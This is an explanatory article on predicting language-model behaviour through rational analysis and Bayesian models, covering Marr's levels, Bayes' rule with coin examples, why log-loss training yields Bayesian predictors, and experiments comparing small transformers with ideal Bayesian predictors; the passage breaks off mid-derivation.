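# Predicting what language models do from rational analysis and Bayesian models

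## What does it mean to explain a model by the problem it was trained to solve?

Rational analysis is a method from cognitive science for predicting a system's behaviour from the problem it has to solve. The researcher states the problem, works out the best solution, and checks whether the system behaves that way. Psychologists developed the method to study human memory, categorisation and reasoning. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually using Bayesian probability theory to work out the best solution. The method requires little or no access to the inside of the network, unlike research that traces a network's circuits.

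### Language models and how they learn

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

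The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Developers first set the weights by next-token prediction. They feed the model a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web, and at each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Developers then fine-tune the model in a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions, matches human preferences and reasons through problems with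 checkable answers.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour still changes with its input. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook shows a prompt that contains two multiple-choice questions with their answers, followed by a third question without one. Worked examples like these often improve the model's answer, although they change only the input and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes from it. This is called in-context learning. Even examples with wrong answers can help, and the textbook's explanation is that examples mainly show the model which task and answer format to expect. This sounds like inference from evidence, and Bayesian accounts treat in-context learning as literally that kind of inference.

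### Marr's levels and the cash register

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a device that processes information, and he used a supermarket cash register to show how they differ.

The computational level covers what a device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of rules that shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the shopper's net spending at zero. Marr points out that these rules define addition mathematically, so the choice of operation follows from the problem.

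The algorithmic level covers how the device writes numbers and the procedure it uses to add numbers written in that form. Cash registers typically use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. Roman numerals would need a different and clumsier procedure for the same sums. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register without any of its wires and transistors.

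Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so some facts can be explained at only one of them. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb, for example, comes from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a box that seems to flip back and forth, and few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the two solid shapes the drawing could equally well depict. Marr also gave priority to the computational level. He compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, whose shapes make sense only in light of aerodynamics.

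Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level concerns next-token prediction and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate this solution. Researchers can often infer these representations and procedures from a model's pattern of errors. At the implementation level, researchers study weights and units and search for circuits such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

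### Anderson's recipe

The psychologist John R. Anderson turned a level of explanation described by Marr into a working procedure. *Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 2025) lists six steps: specifying the system's goals, building a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted, assuming as little as possible about computational limits, deriving the optimal behaviour from these, comparing it with the data, and revising the analysis if the predictions fail. Unusually, Anderson's 1991 article *Is human cognition adaptive?* derives these predictions from the statistics of the environment, without any assumption about the structure of the mind.

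Anderson's best-developed case is memory. If memories become available one after another, a well-adapted memory should first bring up the items its owner is most likely to need, and finding out which items those are requires studying the world. Anderson and his colleague Schooler took headlines from the *New York Times* and treated each appearance of a word as a demand on the reader to recall what the word refers to. The statistics of these demands resembled those Anderson's model had assumed, and they led to predictions that matched the main qualitative effects in human memory experiments. Precise numerical predictions came only decades later, with large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, and those data also required changes to the model.

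For a language model, the goal is the training task, the environment is the distribution of text in the training data, and the computational limits are set by the architecture's number of layers and weights and by how much text it can take in at once.

Critics of rational analysis have long said that its practitioners tell "just-so" stories, inventing an environment that makes the observed behaviour look optimal. The complaint has some force against theories of human cognition, because nobody has a full record of the environment that shaped the human mind. It has almost none against an experiment in which a researcher generates artificial data and trains a small network on them, because the researcher created the environment. Commercial chatbots fall in between. A record of their training environment exists, but the companies that hold it seldom share it, so outsiders use public web text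 as a stand-in. Anderson also admits that rational analyses have mostly reconstructed results that were already known. New predictions are easier to test on language models, because an experiment may take only an afternoon.

The weak point of rational analysis is its assumption of minimal computational limits. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object that exact solutions are often too hard to compute, and that a theory that ignores limits cannot explain the errors they cause. They instead borrow a standard from computer science, where a program is "bounded-optimal" for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Resource-rational analysis applies this standard to minds, but it applies just as naturally to transformers, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer that falls short of the ideal may still be doing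 the best that a network of its size can do. This standard is more realistic, but it lets a theorist who chooses the limits after seeing the results excuse almost any failure.

### Bayes' rule, with a coin

When the data leave the right answer open, the best solution usually comes from Bayes' rule. The rule starts from a set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability $P(h)$, its probability before any data arrive. After data $d$, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is

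$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The likelihood, $P(d\mid h)$, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. A hypothesis therefore gets a higher posterior probability the more plausible it was beforehand and the better it fits the data.

*Technical Introduction* (Griffiths and Yuille, 2011) works through the example of a coin whose chance of heads, $\theta$, is unknown. The hypotheses are all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and a uniform prior weights them equally. If ten tosses give eight heads and two tails, the likelihood is $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$, and with the uniform prior the posterior has the same shape. It peaks at 0.8 but still gives weight to coins closer to fair.

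To forecast the next toss, a Bayesian observer does not pick the single best value of $\theta$. The observer takes the forecast of every hypothesis and averages them, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The result is the posterior predictive, and with a uniform prior it reduces to a simple formula:

$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{\text{heads}+1}{\text{tosses}+2}=\frac{8+1}{10+2}=\frac{9}{12}=0.75.$$

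The forecast is slightly closer to 0.5 than the observed frequency of 0.8. After ten heads in a row, it would be 11/12. These forecasts depend heavily on the prior. After the same ten heads, an observer whose prior was equivalent to having already seen 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails would put the chance of another head at about 0.5025.

Log odds are useful for comparing two hypotheses. If we compare $\theta=0.9$ with $\theta=0.5$ and have no initial preference, the odds start at 1 to 1, and their logarithm is 0. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each head adds about 0.59 and each tail subtracts about 1.61. Eight heads and two tails add up to 1.48, or odds of roughly 4.4 to 1, while ten heads would give odds of 357 to 1. Log odds are a natural scale for measuring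 how a model's behaviour shifts as examples accumulate in its input, because independent pieces of evidence add up.

In the comparison with a language model, the tosses correspond to the tokens in the input. The hypotheses correspond to the sources that might have produced them, such as a language, an author, a kind of document, or a task. The prior corresponds to the information training has stored in the weights about how common each source is. The posterior predictive corresponds to the model's probabilities for the next token. The usual benchmark is the ideal Bayesian predictor, which is the posterior predictive of an observer who knows the possible sources and their prior probabilities, but not which source produced the text.

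### Why the approach appeals for machines

A rational analysis of a language model can start from its training objective, which people wrote down, while a rational analysis of the human mind has to start from a guess about what the mind is for. Ku and colleagues build their case on this difference. They argue that the objective is the one thing researchers understand well about these systems, so it makes sense to reason from it to the behaviour, which they understand badly.

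This approach is also practical because many companies keep the weights of their leading models and most details of the training data private, and let outsiders use the models only through a website or a programming interface. Thomas Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist and one of Ku's co-authors, argued at a Harvard seminar that psychologists are familiar with this problem. The human brain also has opaque training data and mechanisms that are hard to reach, he said, according to Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist*. Researchers have already made some surprising predictions from the training objective alone, including that a model will make more errors when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. They can also use Bayes' rule in reverse to estimate a model's prior from the data it was given and its responses.

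The argument is strongest for a model fresh from next-token prediction. Post-training adds further objectives, and companies describe those in much less detail.

The article on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Marr's levels to argue that the success of neural networks has not made Bayesian models obsolete. A Bayesian model describes the ideal solution to a problem, and a network is a mechanism that might carry it out. Both descriptions can be true at once, just as the theory of addition and a wiring diagram are both true of a cash register, provided the network's procedure comes reasonably close to the ideal solution. A stronger objection is that many Bayesian models of cognition use grammars or logical rules as their hypotheses, and a transformer has neither built in. Defenders reply that the grammars only specify which conclusions a learner favours, and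 that a network can favour the same conclusions without containing a grammar. This reply works if the Bayesian model is a claim about behaviour, but not if it is a claim about what happens inside the network, and researchers do not always make clear which they mean.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When researchers write that a transformer "is Bayesian", they may be making one of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that its outputs match Bayesian inference, that it carries out Bayesian inference, or that a Bayesian model usefully predicts its outputs.

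To show that the outputs match, one compares the model's probabilities with those of the ideal Bayesian predictor on each input. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average score is not enough. In the coin example, a predictor that just repeats the observed frequency gives heads a probability of 0.8 after eight heads in ten tosses, while the ideal predictor gives 0.75. If the true chance is 0.75, forecasting 0.8 raises the expected log loss only from 0.562 to 0.570. But after ten heads in a row, the frequency predictor gives heads a probability of 1, so its loss is infinite if the next toss is tails. An average over a sample without such a run would barely distinguish the two predictors.

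The claim that a model carries out Bayesian inference means that the network internally holds something equivalent to a posterior, updates it as tokens arrive, and computes its output from it. Matching outputs cannot establish this. A device could count heads and tosses, add one to the first count and two to the second, and divide the first by the second. Its predictions would always agree with the ideal predictor's, but it would not represent a single hypothesis about the coin. One could fairly argue that the two counts contain everything the posterior depends on, so the device does Bayesian inference by a shortcut. That argument does not apply to a table of memorised answers, which would also fail on any sequence outside the table. For ordinary language the problem is worse, because nobody knows the true posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) therefore uses artificial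 tasks in which the posterior is known and memorising the answers is computationally infeasible. The paper also separates the question of whether a network carries out Bayesian inference from mathematical results about what training should produce with unlimited data, since those results do not show what a particular finite network has learned.

The claim that a Bayesian model usefully predicts a network's behaviour assumes less about the network but requires more work from the theorist, who has to write down the model and forecast what the network will do. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) claims that its Bayesian model predicts the behaviour of transformers throughout training without access to their weights. Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the deviations show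 what still needs explaining at another level. There is a precedent in psychology, where experiments in the 1960s found that people revise their beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but too slowly. Researchers could use the rule to measure how slow the revision was, even though people were very unlikely to be calculating with it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. A network might do Bayesian inference with a prior that differs from its training distribution, in which case its outputs would differ from the ideal predictor's. A Bayesian model with a few adjustable parameters might predict a network's outputs even when those outputs are far from ideal. Even if a network matched the ideal predictor perfectly, this would be of little use for predicting its outputs on ordinary English text, because nobody can calculate the ideal predictor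 for such text.

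## Why should training on next-token prediction produce Bayesian behaviour?

The program that trains a language model adjusts the weights to lower the log loss and contains no priors or posteriors. But if every training sequence comes from its own source, and the sources are drawn from a fixed prior, the ideal Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest possible expected log loss. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof for neural networks with a memory, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out what prompts can and cannot do.

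### The log-loss argument

Suppose a researcher trains a network on sequences of coin tosses. The researcher has two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and one with a 0.8 chance. For each sequence, the researcher picks one coin at random and tosses only that coin. The network receives the tosses but no label for the coin.

Out of 20,000 sequences, about 10,000 come from each coin. The 0.8 coin starts with heads, heads, tails, heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, so about 1,024 of its sequences begin that way. The probability for the 0.2 coin is 0.0064, which gives about 64 sequences. The next toss is heads in 80% of the 1,024 and 20% of the 64, or about 832 of the 1,088. The network receives the same input in all 1,088 cases, so it has to give the same forecast each time. The forecast with the lowest average log loss is the observed frequency of heads, 832/1,088 = 0.765.

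Bayes' rule gives the same number. The posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 1,024/1,088, or 0.941, so the prediction is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765. The network doesn't have to apply the rule, because the frequencies in the training data already reflect it. Ortega and colleagues describe this as training on samples that Bayes' rule has implicitly filtered.

The general case works the same way. Let $\theta$ be the source and $x_{1:t}$ the tokens so far. The ideal Bayesian predictor's forecast is

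$$p(x_{t+1}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta).$$

This is also the true distribution of the next token across all training sequences that begin with $x_{1:t}$. If the network forecasts $q$ instead, its expected log loss is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{loss of the ideal predictor}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

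$D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from forecasting $q$ when the tokens really follow $p$. It is never negative. Because $\ln z \le z-1$, with equality only at $z=1$, we have $-D = \sum p\ln(q/p) \le \sum p\,(q/p-1) \le 0$, and $D$ is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. Averaging over all the openings in the training distribution, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

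$$\text{expected loss of the network} = \text{expected loss of the ideal predictor} + \text{expected } D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Any predictor that minimizes the expected loss must therefore match the ideal predictor, at least on openings that can occur in training. In the coin example, a forecast of 0.667 instead of 0.765 would raise the expected loss on the next toss from 0.546 to 0.569, so the divergence is 0.023.

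The same set-up explains why learning from context reduces loss. A network that ignored earlier tosses would always predict 0.5, and its log loss would be about 0.19 per toss higher than that of someone who knew which coin it was. The ideal predictor also predicts 0.5 for the first toss, but its total extra loss is limited. It gives any sequence at least $P(\theta^*)$ times the probability that the true source $\theta^*$ gives it, so its total log loss is at most $-\ln P(\theta^*)$ higher than the true source's, however long the sequence. This limit is 0.69 for two equally likely coins, and only 13.8 even for a source with a prior probability of one in a million.

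### The training family supplies the prior

Now suppose the researcher draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1. After three heads and one tail, the ideal forecast for heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.667. The tosses are the same as before, but the different training family gives a different prior.

| Tosses so far | Ideal forecast of heads, biases 0.2 or 0.8 | Ideal forecast of heads, uniform biases |
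|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 heads | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.765 | 0.667 |
| 30 heads, 10 tails | 0.800 | 0.738 |

With two possible coins, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. A tail cancels a head, so the forecast is the same after two heads as after three heads and a tail. In the bottom row, the predictor for uniform biases is approaching the observed frequency of 0.75, but the predictor for two coins has settled on 0.8 because it gives 0.75 no prior probability. *Learning Source Structure* trained one network on each of these families, and each network closely followed the ideal predictor for its family.

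Genewein and colleagues point out that a prompt can only add evidence to a prior that training has already fixed. If a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases receives a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails, its ideal forecast for heads is 0.206, which is close to optimal for a coin of bias 0.2. But no sequence of tosses can turn it into the ideal predictor for a family of two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. That would take a posterior with peaks at both values, and a uniform prior updated on coin tosses always gives a single peak. Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts, which are tuned vectors that need not correspond to any token. These improved the forecasts for the two-coin family but did not make them optimal, whereas retraining the weights could.

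### How a prompt becomes evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) brought the argument closer to language in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish", although its developers did not explicitly train it to learn from lists of examples.

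In one model of text, every training document has a latent concept, such as "short biography". The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of unseen states and emits a token from each. In a biography, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. A predictor that infers the concept from the start of a document will predict the rest better, and it can use the same inference on a prompt whose examples share a concept. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses "concept" broadly enough to cover both a writing style and the coefficients of a regression problem.

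The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. In a biography, an occupation might follow "German", but in the prompt another person's name follows it. These unnatural joins could favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept, $\theta^*$, still wins if, for every rival $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

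The left side is the average evidence against the rival in one example of $k$ tokens, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each token. The right side limits how much the start of an example and the separator between examples can mislead the model. When the condition holds, the log odds against each rival grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples. A net gain of 0.5 per example would give odds of about 148 to 1 after ten examples. With unlimited examples, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding separators. If a rival is too similar to the right concept to meet the condition, its answers are similar too, and under some further assumptions the excess error shrinks roughly as $1/k$.

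The theorem also requires that the prompt's concept be one of the training concepts, that the separator not be much more likely under one concept than another, and that the examples start roughly the way text starts after a separator. Its strongest assumption is that the language model has learned the training distribution exactly. The theorem covers only the top answer in the limit of many examples, so it doesn't give the model's probabilities after, say, three examples.

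Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples did not help when all the training text came from a single concept. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training family. These controls are good evidence that the mixture of concepts matters. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) trained new networks on the same kind of data and estimated their priors from their behaviour. The estimates were noisy but roughly equal across the five concepts, which were about equally common in the training data.

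Other results show that the average loss only loosely constrains behaviour on prompts. In one comparison, a 16-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 85% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Prompts are improbable text under the training distribution, so errors on them barely affect the average loss. In a small transformer, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

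### Choosing a prior by writing a data generator

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used the log-loss argument to develop a practical method for Bayesian prediction. Statisticians can often write down a prior but cannot compute its posterior predictive exactly, and standard approximations repeat a slow calculation for every new dataset. Müller and colleagues instead trained a transformer, which they call a prior-data fitted network, to do the calculation. Their training program repeatedly draws a random task from the prior, generates a dataset from that task, hides some of the answers and adjusts the network to predict them from the rest. The loss again equals the expected divergence from the posterior predictive plus a constant, so a network that minimises it outputs Bayesian forecasts.

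The first tests used Gaussian processes, which are distributions over random functions. When the settings of the process are known, a formula gives the exact answer, and the network's forecasts and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from it. When the settings were unknown and no formula existed, the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either. On 20 small real datasets, with only 30 labelled rows from each, a network trained on artificial data ranked ahead of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

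The best-known descendant is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Its prior is a program that generates random causal networks and reads values from them. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that on tables of up to 10,000 rows TabPFN predicts better in five seconds than any competing method they cite did after four hours of tuning. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes similar success with relational data and time series.

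These networks show that training on log loss can produce Bayesian forecasts in practice, with a prior that the designer sets by choosing the training data. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The training program could generate as much new data as it needed, and the original design left out the order of the examples because order was irrelevant to the task. Developers of language models have a limited supply of text and no explicit prior.

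### From the minimum to a trained network

The proof shows where the minimum of the expected loss lies, but not whether training will reach it. One obstacle is limited data. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention and predicts a number, with squared error as the loss. The ideal forecast is then the posterior mean. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that the network's expected gap from it is at most of the order of

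$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of training prompts, $p$ the number of examples in each, $m$ the number of features the network learns, $d$ the effective dimension of the problem and $\alpha$ a measure of its smoothness. A network with more features can approximate the ideal predictor more closely, but it needs more data. The bound assumes that training has found the best weights for the data it had, so it leaves open whether the usual training methods find them.

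Transformers trained on next-token prediction don't always behave like Bayesian predictors. For a hidden Markov model, the ideal predictor must track the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and update it after every token. A transformer has to do this for the whole sequence with a fixed number of layers. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, prove that $L$ layers are enough for sequences of up to $2^L$ tokens, so ten layers can handle 1,024. The number of layers can grow this slowly because a network can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on.

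In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, transformers failed to learn some hidden Markov models even on short sequences, while recurrent networks, which update a memory token by token, succeeded. In the hard cases, the hidden state rarely mattered for the next token, so most tokens provided no training signal for tracking it. When Hu and colleagues supplied the correct belief state as a training target at every step, transformers learned to compute it in every model tested. The obstacle therefore seems to have been the training signal from next-token prediction, rather than what the architecture could express.

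### Inputs that training rarely or never contained

Log loss weights every input by how often it occurs in training. In the two-coin family, only about one in 60 billion sequences of 100 tosses contains exactly 50 heads, so a network could make any forecast after such a sequence without measurably changing its training loss. The log-loss argument gives no guarantee for inputs longer than any in the training data, and Ortega and colleagues warn that accuracy on these depends on how the network happens to generalise.

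Even a perfect Bayesian predictor can do badly outside its training family. Given a long sequence of tosses of a fair coin, the ideal predictor for the two-coin family spends most of the sequence with nearly all its probability on just one bias, either 0.2 or 0.8. Its extra loss approaches 0.22 per toss, and more data will not reduce it. So when a network makes a mistake on unfamiliar input, it may be matching an ideal predictor whose prior doesn't fit, or it may no longer be matching the ideal predictor. Telling these apart requires calculating what the ideal predictor would have done.

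Some departures from the training conditions are harmless. For example, prior-data fitted networks become more accurate on datasets larger than those they trained on. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, explains this without Bayes' rule. As a dataset grows, each row has less influence on the transformer's forecast, so random variation averages out. The architecture does not guarantee that systematic errors will also shrink. *Universal priors* (2026) explains behaviour on longer inputs with a modified version of Bayes' rule. It assumes the network uses an "α-posterior", which raises the likelihood to a power α before combining it with the prior. With α at 0.5, each coin toss would count as half a toss of evidence.

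### What is the prior for internet text?

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the training distribution of the largest models is unknown, but argue that models should get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. This argument is reasonable for text that resembles the training data but less convincing for unusual prompts, because average loss was a poor guide to how models handled prompts in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

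The argument also assumes that each training sequence is a fresh draw from a stable distribution. Web text is finite and contains many copies of the same passages, and what people write changes over time. A network that sees the same documents repeatedly achieves the lowest possible training loss by memorising them, although small networks sometimes behave as if they had a broader prior than their training tasks. *Learning Source Structure* concludes that when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, the network has no ideal predictor to imitate.

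Even if web text did follow one stable distribution, that distribution would not determine what the hypotheses are. In Pólya's urn, a box starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same kind. After three heads and one tail, four of the six balls are marked "heads", so the chance of drawing heads next is 0.667. The urn gives every sequence the same probability as tossing a coin with a uniformly drawn bias, but it involves no hidden coin. No amount of training on the sequences could distinguish the two descriptions. Similarly, a theorist could describe web text as a mixture of authors, of genres or of tasks, and all three descriptions could imply the same ideal forecasts. The theorist would then still have to choose the hypotheses and the prior over them, because the log-loss argument would fix only the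 forecasts.

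## How closely do small transformers match the ideal Bayesian predictor?

When researchers generate the training data themselves, they can often calculate the ideal Bayesian predictor's forecast after every token and compare it with the network's. Small transformers with enough layers and training usually come very close, often within 0.01 bits per token. (Bits measure log loss in base 2. The best forecast of a fair coin flip has a log loss of one bit, or 0.693 with natural logarithms.) But these transformers fail badly on a few problems that are easy for the ideal predictor.

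### Regression and counting

Some earlier comparisons used regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on lists of inputs $x$ and outputs $f(x)$, with $f$ drawn from a mixture of function families. The network had to infer both the family and the function. The benchmark averaged the candidate functions' answers, weighting each function by its posterior probability. The transformers' errors matched the benchmark's at every prompt length, and so did the coefficients implied by their answers. The match sometimes failed on functions from families outside the training data.

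*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) explains how a transformer could approximate the ideal Bayesian predictor for Gaussian processes. It constructs weights that let the attention layers approximate the posterior mean and variance step by step, and it bounds the error in terms of the number of layers. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

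Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the last few, are closer to text. If the probabilities after each context are independent draws from a Dirichlet prior, the ideal forecast is a smoothed count, like the rule for the coin with a uniform prior. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and "a" has followed the current context three of the four times it appeared. With one imaginary observation for each token, the probability of "a" is (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 0.571. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) found that transformers match this forecast when every sequence begins with a special start marker, which the network can use to add the imaginary observations.

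A transformer's closeness to the ideal predictor is weak evidence if any sensible method would come just as close. *Universal priors* avoids this problem by using estimation tasks on which the ideal estimator makes sizeable errors. The difference between the trained transformer's estimates and the ideal estimator's was small compared with those errors, so the two made nearly the same errors.

### Sources with structure to discover

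In *Learning Source Structure*, Meir Feder and Ruediger Urbanke built sources in which evidence about one context is also evidence about others. Apart from the coins, each source is a Markov chain with a table of transition probabilities, one row for each possible current token. Every sequence has a new table, so the network's weights can store only what the tables have in common.

A predictor's regret is its expected loss on the next token minus the loss of a predictor that knows the table. Even the ideal predictor has some regret, because it doesn't know the table. The gap is the network's regret minus the ideal predictor's. When the test sequences come from the training distribution, the expected gap is the divergence in the log-loss argument, so it cannot be negative.

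The coin experiments show how precisely a network can learn a prior. If a coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8, a predictor that knows these are the only two possibilities should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions compared with one that assumes a uniform prior. The network trained on those two biases beat the network trained on uniformly distributed biases by 2.293 bits.

In a product source, each of the 64 tokens is a label for one square of an 8 × 8 grid. The row follows one Markov chain and the column follows another, independently. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 tables, with 112 free probabilities in total, instead of a 64 × 64 table with 4,032. In the easier version, each label refers to the same square in every sequence. In the harder version, the grid is only 2 × 8, but its 16 labels are reshuffled for every sequence, so the ideal predictor averages over 259,459,200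 possible labellings.

In the shared-base family, all 64 rows of the table are variations on a single unknown distribution, in which a few tokens are common and most are rare. What follows one token is therefore evidence about what follows another. The setting $L$, which ranges from 0 to 8, controls how much the rows differ. At $L=0$ they are identical, and at high values each row concentrates on a few tokens of its own. The uniform-base family is a control with a flat, known base distribution, so the other rows don't help predict which tokens will follow a new token. In pooled training, each sequence comes from one of the three 64-token families and has no label identifying its family.

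The table gives the largest gap at any tested point in a sequence, in bits per token. Where there were two training runs, it uses the worse one.

| Family | Two-layer network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Product, known labels | 0.124 | 0.049 (four layers) |
| Product, hidden labels | 0.13 | 0.025 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base | 0.220 | 0.007 (eight layers) |
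| Pooled, first four tokens | 0.020 | 0.008 (four layers) |

The gap between small transformers and the ideal Bayesian predictor often peaks partway through a sequence. The ideal forecast is close to the prior early on and close to the observed frequencies late in the sequence. In between, the right balance of the two is harder to learn. For hidden labels, the peak comes at 256 tokens, when some labellings are clearly wrong but many remain plausible.

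The effects of layers and training are also clearest when the labels are hidden. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's regret is 0.038 bits, while two-layer networks had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs. A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 labels as an ordinary Markov chain has a regret of 0.124, so there is little sign that the two-layer networks used the pairs. Four times as much training lowered their regrets only to 0.128 and 0.120. Eight-layer networks trained for that long reached 0.040 in both runs.

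Feder and Urbanke suggest that the task requires first counting what follows each label, then comparing the counts to see which labels belong together, and finally making a forecast. They did not look inside the networks to check this. Besides having more layers, the eight-layer networks had about 26 million weights instead of half a million, and a different training schedule. Results also varied with the random seed. Two four-layer networks with the same longer training but different seeds ended at 0.107 and 0.056.

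Over 1,024 predictions, the ideal predictor's total loss is 27.50 bits higher than it would be if it knew the labelling, just under the theoretical limit of $\log_2 259{,}459{,}200 = 27.95$ bits. The eight-layer networks' total loss is another 8.5 to 9.6 bits higher.

### Tests beyond the learning curve

Feder and Urbanke then derived predictions about how the trained networks would behave in more specific situations. They kept the weights fixed and gave neither the networks nor the ideal predictor a description of the test conditions.

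| Test | How the prediction is obtained | Predicted (bits) | Measured (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels: regret at $L=4$ | Find the best fit that two independent chains can give to the scrambled source | 2.237 in the limit | 2.309 after 1,024 tokens |
| Two new tables: added regret after 1,024 tokens | Double the network's added regret with one new table | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| First appearance of a token, shared base: saving over a uniform forecast at $L=1$ after 64 tokens | Calculate the ideal forecast from the other rows | 0.799 | 0.793 |
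| First appearance, uniform base: the same saving | The other rows carry no information about the new one | 0 | within 0.0005 of 0 |
| Copying: gain from token order at $L=3$ after 64 tokens | Compare the ideal predictor with one that uses only token frequencies | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Copying at $L=0$ | The same comparison | below 0 | below 0 |

In the scrambled-label test, the network had learned which label belongs to which square of the chessboard. The researchers then permuted the labels at random and kept the permutation fixed throughout the sequence. The source is just as predictable as before, but its apparent rows and columns no longer move independently. The ideal predictor for the training family can only fit two independent chains. If $R$ and $C$ are the apparent row and column, and $R'$ and $C'$ are the next ones, its regret in the long run is

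$$\underbrace{H(R'\mid R)+H(C'\mid C)}_{\text{two separate chains}}\;-\;\underbrace{H(R',C'\mid R,C)}_{\text{true source}}.$$

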